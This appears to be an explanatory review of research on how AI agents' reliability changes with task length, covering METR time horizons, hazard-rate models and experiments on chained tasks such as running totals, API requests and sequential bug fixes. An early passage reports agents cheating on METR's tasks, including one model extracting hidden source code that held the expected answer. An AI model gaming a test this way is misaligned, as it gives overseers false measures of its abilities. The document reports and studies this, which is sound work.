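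Errors in the human times also make the horizons uncertain. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend across models is much more certain than any one model's horizon.

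Cheating has become another problem. In METR's terms, an agent cheats if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On tasks longer than eight hours, Metavert notes, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores such runs, as METR (2026) reported in June:

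- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs in which the agent cheated, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at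 work that calls for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### From a constant hazard to a declining one

In his May 2025 paper *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple explanation for METR's first results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task, so its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The model requires only that the chance of completing an hour of work is the same whether the hour is counted as a single task, as six ten-minute tasks or in any other way. Tasks do not have to divide neatly into equal parts.

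Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise, to the 32% that a constant hazard implies. The exponential curve also fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

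People's success rates fell more slowly than that curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them with about 6% success at twelve hours. Their actual rate was above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption in January with the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to study the lifetimes of patients and machine parts. With T₅₀ as the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of human length t is

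S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with length. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

With k = 0.6, the success rate on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon is 0.5^(2^0.6), or 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, it is 0.5^(0.1^0.6), or 84%, compared with 93%. An agent with a declining hazard therefore succeeds more often than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than its horizon, but less often on shorter ones. The table extends the comparison and adds METR's logistic curve with its average slope.

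| Human time, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% | 98% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 12% |

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he did so because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and sees little change in it over the years. Models improved because their hazard fell at every length.

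The Weibull curve has no clear advantage over METR's logistic one, though. Hamilton fitted both curves to 14 language models. Each fitted seven of them better, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon, where most of the information lies, and separate at the extremes. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes under a constant hazard, three and a half minutes on the logistic curve in the table, and 37 seconds on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. With these round parameters, the logistic and Weibull figures differ by a factor of about six. Ord, working from Hamilton's results, puts the difference at a factor of twenty.

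Nobody knows the 99% horizon of any current agent, even roughly, although much useful work requires that level of reliability. METR does not report one because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that measuring horizons at failure rates around one in ten thousand would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

### Whether agents improve during a run

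Hamilton concludes that models do not accumulate errors and that "in fact they get better over time". This conclusion would support the strong threshold hypothesis if it described single runs.

The data cannot show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In a medical survival study, researchers follow the same patients and record when each one dies. METR's data record whether a run succeeded, and Hamilton's curve compares the results of ten-minute tasks with those of ten-hour tasks, without showing how far into a ten-hour task an agent made its fatal mistake. Failures per human minute are lower on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

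That number can fall even if no agent improves during a run. A mixture of easy and hard tasks has this effect, as Ord had already pointed out in a footnote to his half-life paper. Measuring time in human minutes may also contribute. If long tasks contain more routine typing, which takes a person an hour but an agent one action, the agent's failures per human minute would fall even if its failures per action stayed the same. Hamilton acknowledges part of the problem and writes "task time/difficulty" throughout, because the data do not separate the two.

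Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also suggests that the risk of failure per human minute varies with task length. The paper refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should complete only 21% of thirty-minute tasks, but on Fithian's curve it would do only slightly worse on the longer ones. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flat stretch could come from the particular tasks METR included at those lengths, but even then length itself would not be what drives success.

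The difference between agents and people is similarly hard to interpret. Hamilton suggests people have a lower k because they are better at correcting their errors. But as Ord noted in 2025, the human curve combines people of different ability, which by itself makes the hazard appear to decline. METR adds that many of the people who failed did so for reasons that don't apply to models.

None of this supports the degradation hypothesis either, although a falling hazard across the suite could hide a decline within runs. A tester would need more than the final result of each run to detect such a decline.

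### Success and failure cluster by task

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative than the shape of the curve. Under the threshold hypothesis, success depends on whether an agent is capable of that kind of task, so it should succeed nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others. If random slips are the main cause of failure, the agent should have a mix of successes and failures on most tasks near the 50% horizon.

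When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, it reported the model's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR currently runs each task six times. If each run had an even chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only 3% of tasks, whereas GPT-5 had uniform results on about two-thirds.

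Human time cannot account for this split, because the longest of these tasks is only twice as long as the shortest. With a slope of 0.6, the logistic curve predicts 59% success at 90 minutes and 44% at three hours. Other properties of the tasks must explain most of the difference between the tasks a model always completes and those it never completes. These properties seem to affect many models alike, since different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Human time predicts success much better over the full range of tasks, from seconds to many hours, where its logarithm explains about 80% of the variation in the models' average success.

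A simple model produces both the clustering and the smooth decline. In it, each task is a set of subtasks drawn at random from a large pool, and the agent always succeeds at 98% of the pool and always fails at the other 2%. Tasks with more subtasks take people longer. The agent can do every subtask in about half of the tasks that have 34, and its success rate across tasks with n subtasks is 0.98ⁿ. A 2% chance of a random slip at each subtask would produce the same curve, but this agent never slips at random and gets the same result every time it repeats a task. In this model, horizons grow because training covers more of the pool.

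An agent that fails through random slips may well succeed on a second attempt, while an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail again. Adding more of the same work to a task makes the first agent more likely to fail but doesn't change the second agent's chances. GPT-5's results suggest that both kinds of failure are common near the 50% horizon, and that missing skills cause failures on at least as many tasks as slips do. That fits the threshold hypothesis reasonably well.

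Six successes in six attempts do not show the level of mastery that the hypothesis requires for very long tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed on all six attempts 53% of the time, so a perfect score in a test this small may hide a failure rate that is far too high for a task with a hundred stages.

### Why the longer tasks are harder

Longer tasks may more often require something that agents lack. One candidate is judgement, because longer projects involve more design choices and more negotiation with the people who want the result. METR's tasks are cleaner than this because software has to be able to score them, but some are messier than others. METR rated the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes during the task or resources are limited, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same human length. The weak results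 on judgement in the November update also support this explanation. OpenAI's figures on research tasks inside the company may support it too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites them as evidence that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. But real research differs from METR's suite in many ways, so the gap doesn't show that judgement is the cause.

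Longer tasks may also require specialised knowledge. Many of METR's longer tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning that assume some experience in the field. Language models know these fields well, so a lack of such knowledge is a less convincing explanation for METR's results, but it could matter more for long projects in other occupations.

Poor management of time and effort is better documented, at least for early models. METR's researchers read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that the agent had given up too soon in 16 of them. Among 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 cases, compared with two for o1. The samples are small and o1's failures came on harder tasks, but the drop suggests that models got a good deal better at recovering from mistakes within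 about a year.

Random slips remain the natural explanation when an agent has mixed results on a task. They explain the whole suite less well, because a constant rate of slips per human minute would produce neither the declining hazard nor the large differences between domains.

The remaining explanation is closest to the degradation hypothesis. Developers train models mostly on short tasks, partly because a fixed amount of computing power is enough for more of them. Late in a long run, an agent may therefore face a context unlike anything in its training, full of its own earlier output and errors. METR's results are compatible with this explanation but can't distinguish it from the others. An agent that fails a ten-hour task because its context has become cluttered gets the same score as one that never knew how to do the task.

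### Domains in which length hardly matters

METR also applied its method to other benchmarks, and in some of them human time or other measures of length predicted success poorly. The clearest case is video question answering, where Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If the hazard were constant, a success rate of 81.7% at two minutes would fall to almost zero at thirty.

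To check whether irrelevant footage explained the weak relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, a result consistent with no effect. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video needs about as many reasoning steps as one about a short video. The finding shows that a longer input need not make a task harder, but it has little bearing on agents that must take hundreds of actions.

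Price was also a poor predictor of success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, success fell steeply as the time humans needed increased. METR attributes this to the harder problems being harder in ways other than length.

The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, come closer to what the threshold hypothesis predicts. For GPT-4 Turbo, which is fairly weak on this benchmark, questions that took people longer seemed to be much harder than quick ones. For the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the time a person needed made little difference. Length seems to have stopped mattering once the model had mastered the material. But the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of lengths, and a model close to the maximum score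 has little room to show any difference. On METR's own suite and on LiveCodeBench, the slope stayed about the same as models improved. The hypothesis could still hold there, because a better model may have mastered more kinds of task while the remaining ones are still beyond it.

The threshold hypothesis's boldest claim is about long tasks that split trivially into short ones, which METR deliberately leaves out of its suite. A typical long task in the suite is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem. The suite therefore does not test how well an agent would do on a thousand similar problems in a row, or whether its work would get worse along the way.

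## Controlled experiments that lengthen one kind of task

Other researchers have built experiments from the easily divided tasks that METR leaves out, because adding more of the same work shows the effect of length while the kind of work stays the same. In some of these experiments, models fail far more often than their success rate on single units of the work would predict, and in one they fail far less often.

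### A running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that a small model can do a single step almost perfectly. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so it can fail only in execution, meaning carrying out steps already chosen for it.

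The experiment uses two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs in which every total so far is right. Turn accuracy is the share in which the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model has got worse at individual steps, which Mittal's string-editing task could not show.

The first tests covered seven openly available models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% on each turn would make no mistakes through turn 15 in 86% of runs.

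The first turn is easier than the rest, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up one value and repeat it. That could explain a drop after the first turn, but turn accuracy kept falling as the runs continued.

Most of the models started with the same near-perfect accuracy, but larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones. A short test would have missed this difference. Models stayed close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the values. Multiplying the separate scores for lookup and addition would have predicted almost no failures on the combined task.

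### Planting errors in the history

Turn accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers they wrote, and varied the share that were wrong. The context was equally long in every condition, so any difference in accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the errors in it.

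With no errors in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The harm shrank as models grew, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. The suggested explanation for this self-conditioning is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, so it can pick up a pattern of mistakes from its own answers just as it picks up a pattern from correct examples in its instructions.

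This is very direct evidence of degradation, because the same step at the same point in the run becomes harder when only the history changes. But self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early, because its history contained no mistakes until then.

If a bad history causes the decline, removing it should help. Gemma3 12B did last much longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and other researchers have used the same idea to complete a puzzle of over a million steps. Dropping old turns is easy in the running-total task because the model needs only the latest total, whereas a coding agent may need a decision it made hours ago. Asking the models to recheck their totals on every turn was less successful. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows and they collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched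 on hardly benefited, and they often failed at the checking itself, sometimes because they made new arithmetic errors.

### What written reasoning changes

A thinking model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test with Qwen3's thinking models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

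They offer two possible reasons. Training on results may weaken a model's habit of continuing whatever pattern it sees. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn afresh. Its written reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models prompted this way still made more errors after a history of errors, although a program had written the earlier reasoning in that test.

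The clearest evidence of self-conditioning comes from non-thinking models, but most current agents run on thinking models. The evidence that thinking models are immune to it comes from one family of models doing sums. An agent's mistakes can also survive in the files it has changed, and deleting its old reasoning does not remove them.

Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether something similar happens in more realistic work. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one, and the annotations don't include a comparison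 with the same agent given a clean history.

Written reasoning also allows a model to do much more in a single turn. In another test, the researchers gave the models all the words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model tested got past six words. With it, results varied widely among the leading models of 2025. The last column of the table shows the error rate per word that would produce each result if errors were independent and never corrected.

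| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

These error rates all correspond to accuracies above 99.8% per word, yet the longest list is 18 times as long as the shortest. GPT-5 comes close to the mastery that the threshold hypothesis requires for tasks with hundreds of stages. In principle a model can add a list in any order, so the researchers also had the models multiply a chain of small matrices. Reasoning again made a large difference, and without it the models could not multiply even two matrices.

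Thinking models that received ten words on every turn still succeeded less often as the run went on, though larger models kept succeeding for longer. Taking the most common of several answers from a model helped only slightly. Voting removes errors that appear in only a few of the answers, so the small gain suggests that models tended to repeat many of their errors in the same context.

### A limit on counting

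An even simpler task gives a less encouraging result for reasoning. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 126 language model variants how many times a letter appeared in a list such as "a, a, a, a". They switched off all tools so the models could not write a program to count. Each test began with 16 lists of about 32 letters. A model moved on to longer lists if its average error stayed below 5% of the list's length.

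Every model had a counting limit far below the amount of text it could accept. Up to that limit, its answers were typically exact. Beyond it, the answers jumped rather than drifting gradually, landing on round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true count was far off. Gemma 3 27B counted correctly up to 26 letters, made its first mistake at 27, and soon answered 60 and later 100 for lists of many different lengths.

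A constant error rate per letter would not produce this pattern. Dai and Fan found a quantity in Gemma's internal activity that rose in a straight line with the true count, then stopped doing so at the point where the answers failed. They infer that a model has a limited supply of internal states for counting, like fingers, and guesses when it runs out. Changing the letter or the punctuation moved the limit for several models, which also suggests they were not applying a general rule of adding one.

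Reasoning versions of the models often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but their limits were only slightly higher or even lower. Reasoning helped far more in the running-total experiment, where it raised the limit from six steps to hundreds or thousands. A model in that experiment adds up the values of different words, so it can keep its place by writing down each word and the total so far. A row of identical letters has nothing to mark the model's place, and Dai and Fan argue that later reasoning cannot reconstruct a tally that the model lost while reading.

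Other tasks also used up the capacity to count. GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question at the same time, and the added question caused more errors than irrelevant text of the same length. An agent that must track its progress while solving hard problems could have a similar problem.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model that can do something once can repeat it indefinitely. But counting letters in one prompt tests how a model reads, and the model never carries out the thousand steps one at a time. An agent could count the letters with one line of code. *SokoBench* (2026), a benchmark of simplified box-pushing puzzles, has a similar limitation. Models planned steadily worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves, but they had to produce the plan in a single pass.

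### Chains of API requests

Agents usually see the results of their actions, and when they do, they can perform much better than their record on short tasks predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated web services, which the agents used through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another. In one task, a nightly data transfer fails because an access token has expired. The error message gives the address that issues new tokens. The agent must get one, fetch the latest reading, and report its value and reference number.

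Each simulated service, or "world", has a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. The benchmark contains 241 standalone subtasks and 226 chains, in which the agent starts at the beginning of the storyline and must deliver the result of a later subtask. Each model attempted every task five times. To pass, an agent had to leave the service in the right state and fill in an answer form correctly.

The agents completed 93% of single subtasks. They completed 74% of chains of 20, excluding two worlds that no model could complete. The product baseline for those chains is 41%, which gives a horizon residual of ln(0.41/0.74), or about −0.59. Wan and colleagues calculated the baseline separately for each model and world, so differences in model ability or world difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap.

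The result seems to support the middle version of the threshold hypothesis only if the chains required the agent to complete all 20 subtasks. In that version, agents do better on long tasks than their performance on the individual stages would suggest.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

A chain did not usually require the agent to complete every subtask. The benchmark grades only the final subtask and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, and it was designed to have few such dependencies. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 requests, fewer than one per subtask. An average success rate of about 95.7% per subtask gives the baseline of 41% for 20 subtasks, but it gives 74% for about seven, so the entire gap would disappear if a typical chain tested only seven.

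The number of answers required also widens the gap. An agent doing 20 separate subtasks has to deliver 20 answers, and the baseline includes every chance of getting one wrong, while an agent working through a chain delivers only one. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that selective grading plausibly explains part of the difference. They suggest that the rest reflects real competence, because a model that handles the early part of a world tends to handle the later part too, but they do not estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

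The result also depends on excluding the worlds that no model could complete. Across the whole benchmark, all 19 models failed 18 of the 226 chains on every attempt. A reference solution passed each of these chains, so they were possible, but the grader checked intermediate steps that the agent's instructions did not mention, which is a good reason to exclude them. However, 17 of the 18 come from the two worlds that enforced intermediate steps most strictly, and a fair comparison with the product baseline requires strict enforcement. With both worlds included, success on 20-subtask chains is 61%. If their baseline were also about 41%, the residual would shrink to roughly −0.39.

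Only nine chains of 20 subtasks remain after the exclusion, one from each world. The agents passed just 4% and 18% of runs in two worlds, but the published totals imply that they passed about 92% in the other seven, almost exactly their rate on single subtasks. Those two worlds therefore account for almost all of the fall from 93% to 74%. Without the world where agents passed 4% of runs, the average would be 83%.

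In 77% of the failed runs on the nine chains, the service was in the correct state but the agent failed at the very end, by submitting a wrong value, leaving out a field or not filling in the form at all. All but two of these 169 failures occurred in the same two worlds, which suggests a problem with those tasks, such as an unclear request. The failures could also fit the degradation hypothesis, if the agent forgot what it had to report after some 15 requests. Testing each world's last subtask alone and comparing the success rate with that at the end of the chain would help to decide between the explanations.

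Repeated attempts suggest that failures depend more on whether a model can do a particular task than on random slips, as GPT-5's results on METR's suite did. If a model passed each task 88% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all five attempts on 53% of tasks. For the leading models, the share of tasks passed on all five attempts was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the success rate on single attempts. The gap was 26 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so random slips appear to matter much more for some smaller models.

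All five researchers work for Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge agents that use APIs. They have published the answer keys and 44,362 run records, so others can regrade the chains. Models from one developer created the worlds, checked that the subtasks were solvable and were among those tested, although a model from another developer scored highest on the longest chains.

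### Extending tasks in four domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues found the opposite pattern with HORIZON, a benchmark that extends short tasks in four domains. They added necessary steps to operating-system and database tasks. For web tasks and a simulated pair of robot arms, they joined several short tasks. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in more than 3,100 runs.

Success was stable or declined slowly over the first extensions, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extensions in web tasks, and later in operating-system and database tasks. This doesn't show that agents are worse at long web tasks in general, because each extension added a whole new task in the web domain but typically only one or two permission checks in the operating-system domain.

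The robot tasks have the most detailed results. The table compares them with a product baseline calculated from the shortest tasks, assuming that the four levels contain one, two, three and four tasks.

| Level | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, baseline | Claude Sonnet 4, observed | Claude Sonnet 4, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 41% | 86% | 26% | 93% |
| 3 | 26% | 79% | 11% | 89% |
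| 4 | 7% | 74% | 4% | 86% |

The residual for GPT-5-mini is about 0.7 at the second level and 2.3 at the fourth. For Claude Sonnet 4, it is about 1.3 and 3.1. The samples look small, since every observed rate is a multiple of 1/27. Still, the residual's sign doesn't depend much on the assumption about levels, because compounding alone could explain GPT-5-mini's first drop only if the second level contained about twelve tasks.

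The cause is probably not an agent getting worse over time, because in these tests the model wrote a complete plan before the robot moved and got no feedback from the robot's actions. Combining the tasks made the planning harder as well as longer. In one failed run, the plan had an arm pick up a second cube while it was still holding the first, a mistake that can't happen in a task with one cube.

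The way the researchers selected the starting tasks biases the web and operating-system results. They kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run, and some of these successes were probably lucky. If so, the model's true success rate on the short tasks was lower than it appeared, and part of the later decline is a return to that rate.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that failures of planning and memory become dominant as tasks get longer. They classify three types of failure as mainly long-horizon problems:

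- The agent stops following an instruction that is still in its context, for example by buying a refurbished item after choosing to see only new ones.
- It builds on an earlier mistake, such as a database table from which it forgot to exclude deleted records.
- It loses information that no longer fits in its context.

Their examples make this plausible. One web agent read the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but kept leaving the page to look elsewhere and ran out of steps without reporting it. However, the published breakdown combines runs of all lengths in each domain, so it shows which failures are common but not which become more common with length. A language model assigned the failure labels. On 40 failed runs, its labels agreed well with a human reviewer's, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while two human reviewers reached only 0.61 with each other.

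### Recovery as a separate skill

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) measures how often an agent repairs its mistakes, which the studies above do not. A model extends and reorganises a growing program through a chain of Python tasks. Tests check each step, and the model gets one chance to correct its work if a test fails. Of the ten models tested, GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from the largest share of failures. But the two abilities were only partly correlated, and some smaller models recovered well but completed chains of moderate length.

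Recovering from errors can matter more than accuracy on the first try. Suppose one model gets 95% of steps right on the first try and repairs half of its failures, while another gets 90% right and repairs 80%. If a failed repair ends the chain, the first model gets through 97.5% of steps and has about a 50% chance of completing 27 in a row. The second gets through 98% and has the same chance of completing 34. Without repairs, those lengths would fall to about 14 and 7 steps.

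A second chance helps the model only if a test reveals the fault, and the tests may all miss a weakness in the program's design until a later step depends on it.

### Why the residuals have different signs

All the experiments in the table start from work that the models do well in small amounts. The experiments differ in what information a model gets during the run and in how closely the long task matches the short ones.

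| Experiment | Horizon residual | Feedback during the run | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, no written reasoning | Positive | None | The first turn is easier than later ones |
| Counting letters | Near zero up to the limit, then large and positive | None | The model does not carry out the steps one at a time |
| Robot arms | Positive | None | Combined tasks require extra planning |
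| API chains | Negative | A response to every request | A chain does not test every subtask |

Feedback is one likely reason for the disagreement. If a model adds a number wrongly, nothing in the next turn reveals the mistake, and the error counts as final. An agent that sends a faulty request usually receives an error message and can try again. In the two-state model, the repair rate is close to zero in the first three experiments and may be high in the last. But feedback alone would not make the API residual negative, because agents also received feedback when they did the subtasks one at a time. The longer run would have to help in some other way, such as by making the agent familiar with the service or by producing a later error that exposes an earlier one.

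The grading differs just as much. The running total and the letter count are right only if every part is right, while an API agent can skip work that the final result does not need. This difference could reverse the sign of length's effect on performance, even if the agents were equally good at every step. The models also differ, since the API tests included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both much newer than any model in the running-total or robot experiments.

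For some systems, the positive residuals refute the weak version of the threshold hypothesis. A model that answers without written reasoning can be almost perfect at one sum and still fail at a long series of them. For thinking models that see the results of their actions, the evidence is compatible with the weak version but does not yet establish the middle version, because selective grading alone might explain the API result. Researchers could settle much of this by running the same API chains with every intermediate subtask stated in the instructions and graded, then comparing the results with a baseline that counts only one final answer.

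## Experiments in which agents inherit their own earlier work

A coding agent that fixes one bug and moves on to the next works on code it has already changed. If the earlier fix was incomplete, the next one may fail no matter how well the agent carries it out. The running-total experiment could not show this kind of damage, because the model's earlier work existed only as text in its context. Several studies from 2026 test for it by giving agents the same stage of a task twice, once from a correct starting point and once from the agent's own earlier work.

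### Fixing three bugs in a row

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains. Each chain follows one project's bugs in the order its developers fixed them, and the fixes overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. All but three of the chains contain three bugs. Seven models worked through every chain under three conditions:

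- The agent starts each bug from a correct repository (the project's store of code), which contains the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs.
- The agent starts from the repository as its own earlier fixes left it, in a new conversation.
- The agent starts from its own repository and also keeps the conversation from the earlier bugs.

On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct repositories, 36.5% when they started from their own, and 36.9% when they also kept the conversation. The table gives these rates by the bug's place in the chain, averaged over the seven models. The last column gives the share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug.

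| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Every bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repository | 55% | 63% | 65% | 20% |
| Agent's own repository, new conversation | 56% | 35% | 22% | 17% |
| Agent's own repository, same conversation | 55% | 35% | 23% | 17% |

The first bug served as a control because the agent had not inherited any work yet, and success rates on it were the same in all three conditions. By the third bug, agents working on their own code succeeded about a third as often as agents with a clean start. Harder bugs cannot explain this decline, because the later bugs were slightly easier than the first when agents started from correct code.

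The agents' earlier work caused later failures through both unnecessary edits and omissions. In one project, the developers' fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another project, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed even though the agent had changed the right file correctly, because that file relied on code the agent had left out earlier. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one.

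They also retested later bugs starting from a correct repository. Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same system fixed from the clean start, and they attribute these failures to the agent's accumulated errors. This count is weaker evidence than the table, because an agent that fixes such bugs about 64% of the time would pass many retests by chance even if the inherited code had done no harm. The success rates by position also imply about 900 failures on second and third bugs, so the count of 663 seems to leave some out.

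### How one failed fix affects the rest of a chain

Success on individual bugs fell by more than a third, but the share of chains in which agents fixed every bug fell only from 20% to 17%. The 20% comes from separate attempts at each bug from a correct starting point, so it estimates the product baseline, calculated chain by chain. This gives a rough horizon residual of ln(0.20/0.17), or about 0.16. The residual is small but probably positive, since the share of fully fixed chains fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and scaffold.

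The reason is that most of the damage occurs in chains that have already failed. Agents working on their own code in a new conversation fixed the third bug in 22% of runs and all three bugs in about 17%, so they fixed the third after missing an earlier one in only about 5% of runs. They fixed the second bug only 35% of the time, which means that they had missed at least one bug before the third in at least 65% of runs. After an earlier failure, agents therefore fixed the third bug no more than about 8% of the time. After two successful fixes, they fixed it about half the time or more, compared with 65% from a clean start.

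Variation in difficulty between chains explains little of the difference. When agents started from correct code, their results on the three bugs in a chain were close to independent.

In terms of the two-state model, the repair rate was close to zero. The agent received only the description of the current bug and was not told that an earlier fix had failed. To repair it, the agent would have had to notice the fault, work out what was missing and finish the earlier fix as well as the current one.

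Whether this counts as degradation depends on what the user needs. If every bug must be fixed, the user loses little beyond what compounding predicts, but a user who benefits from each fix separately loses a great deal, because one failure spoils work the agent could otherwise have done. The agent may be no worse at fixing bugs late in the chain, but the job is harder there.

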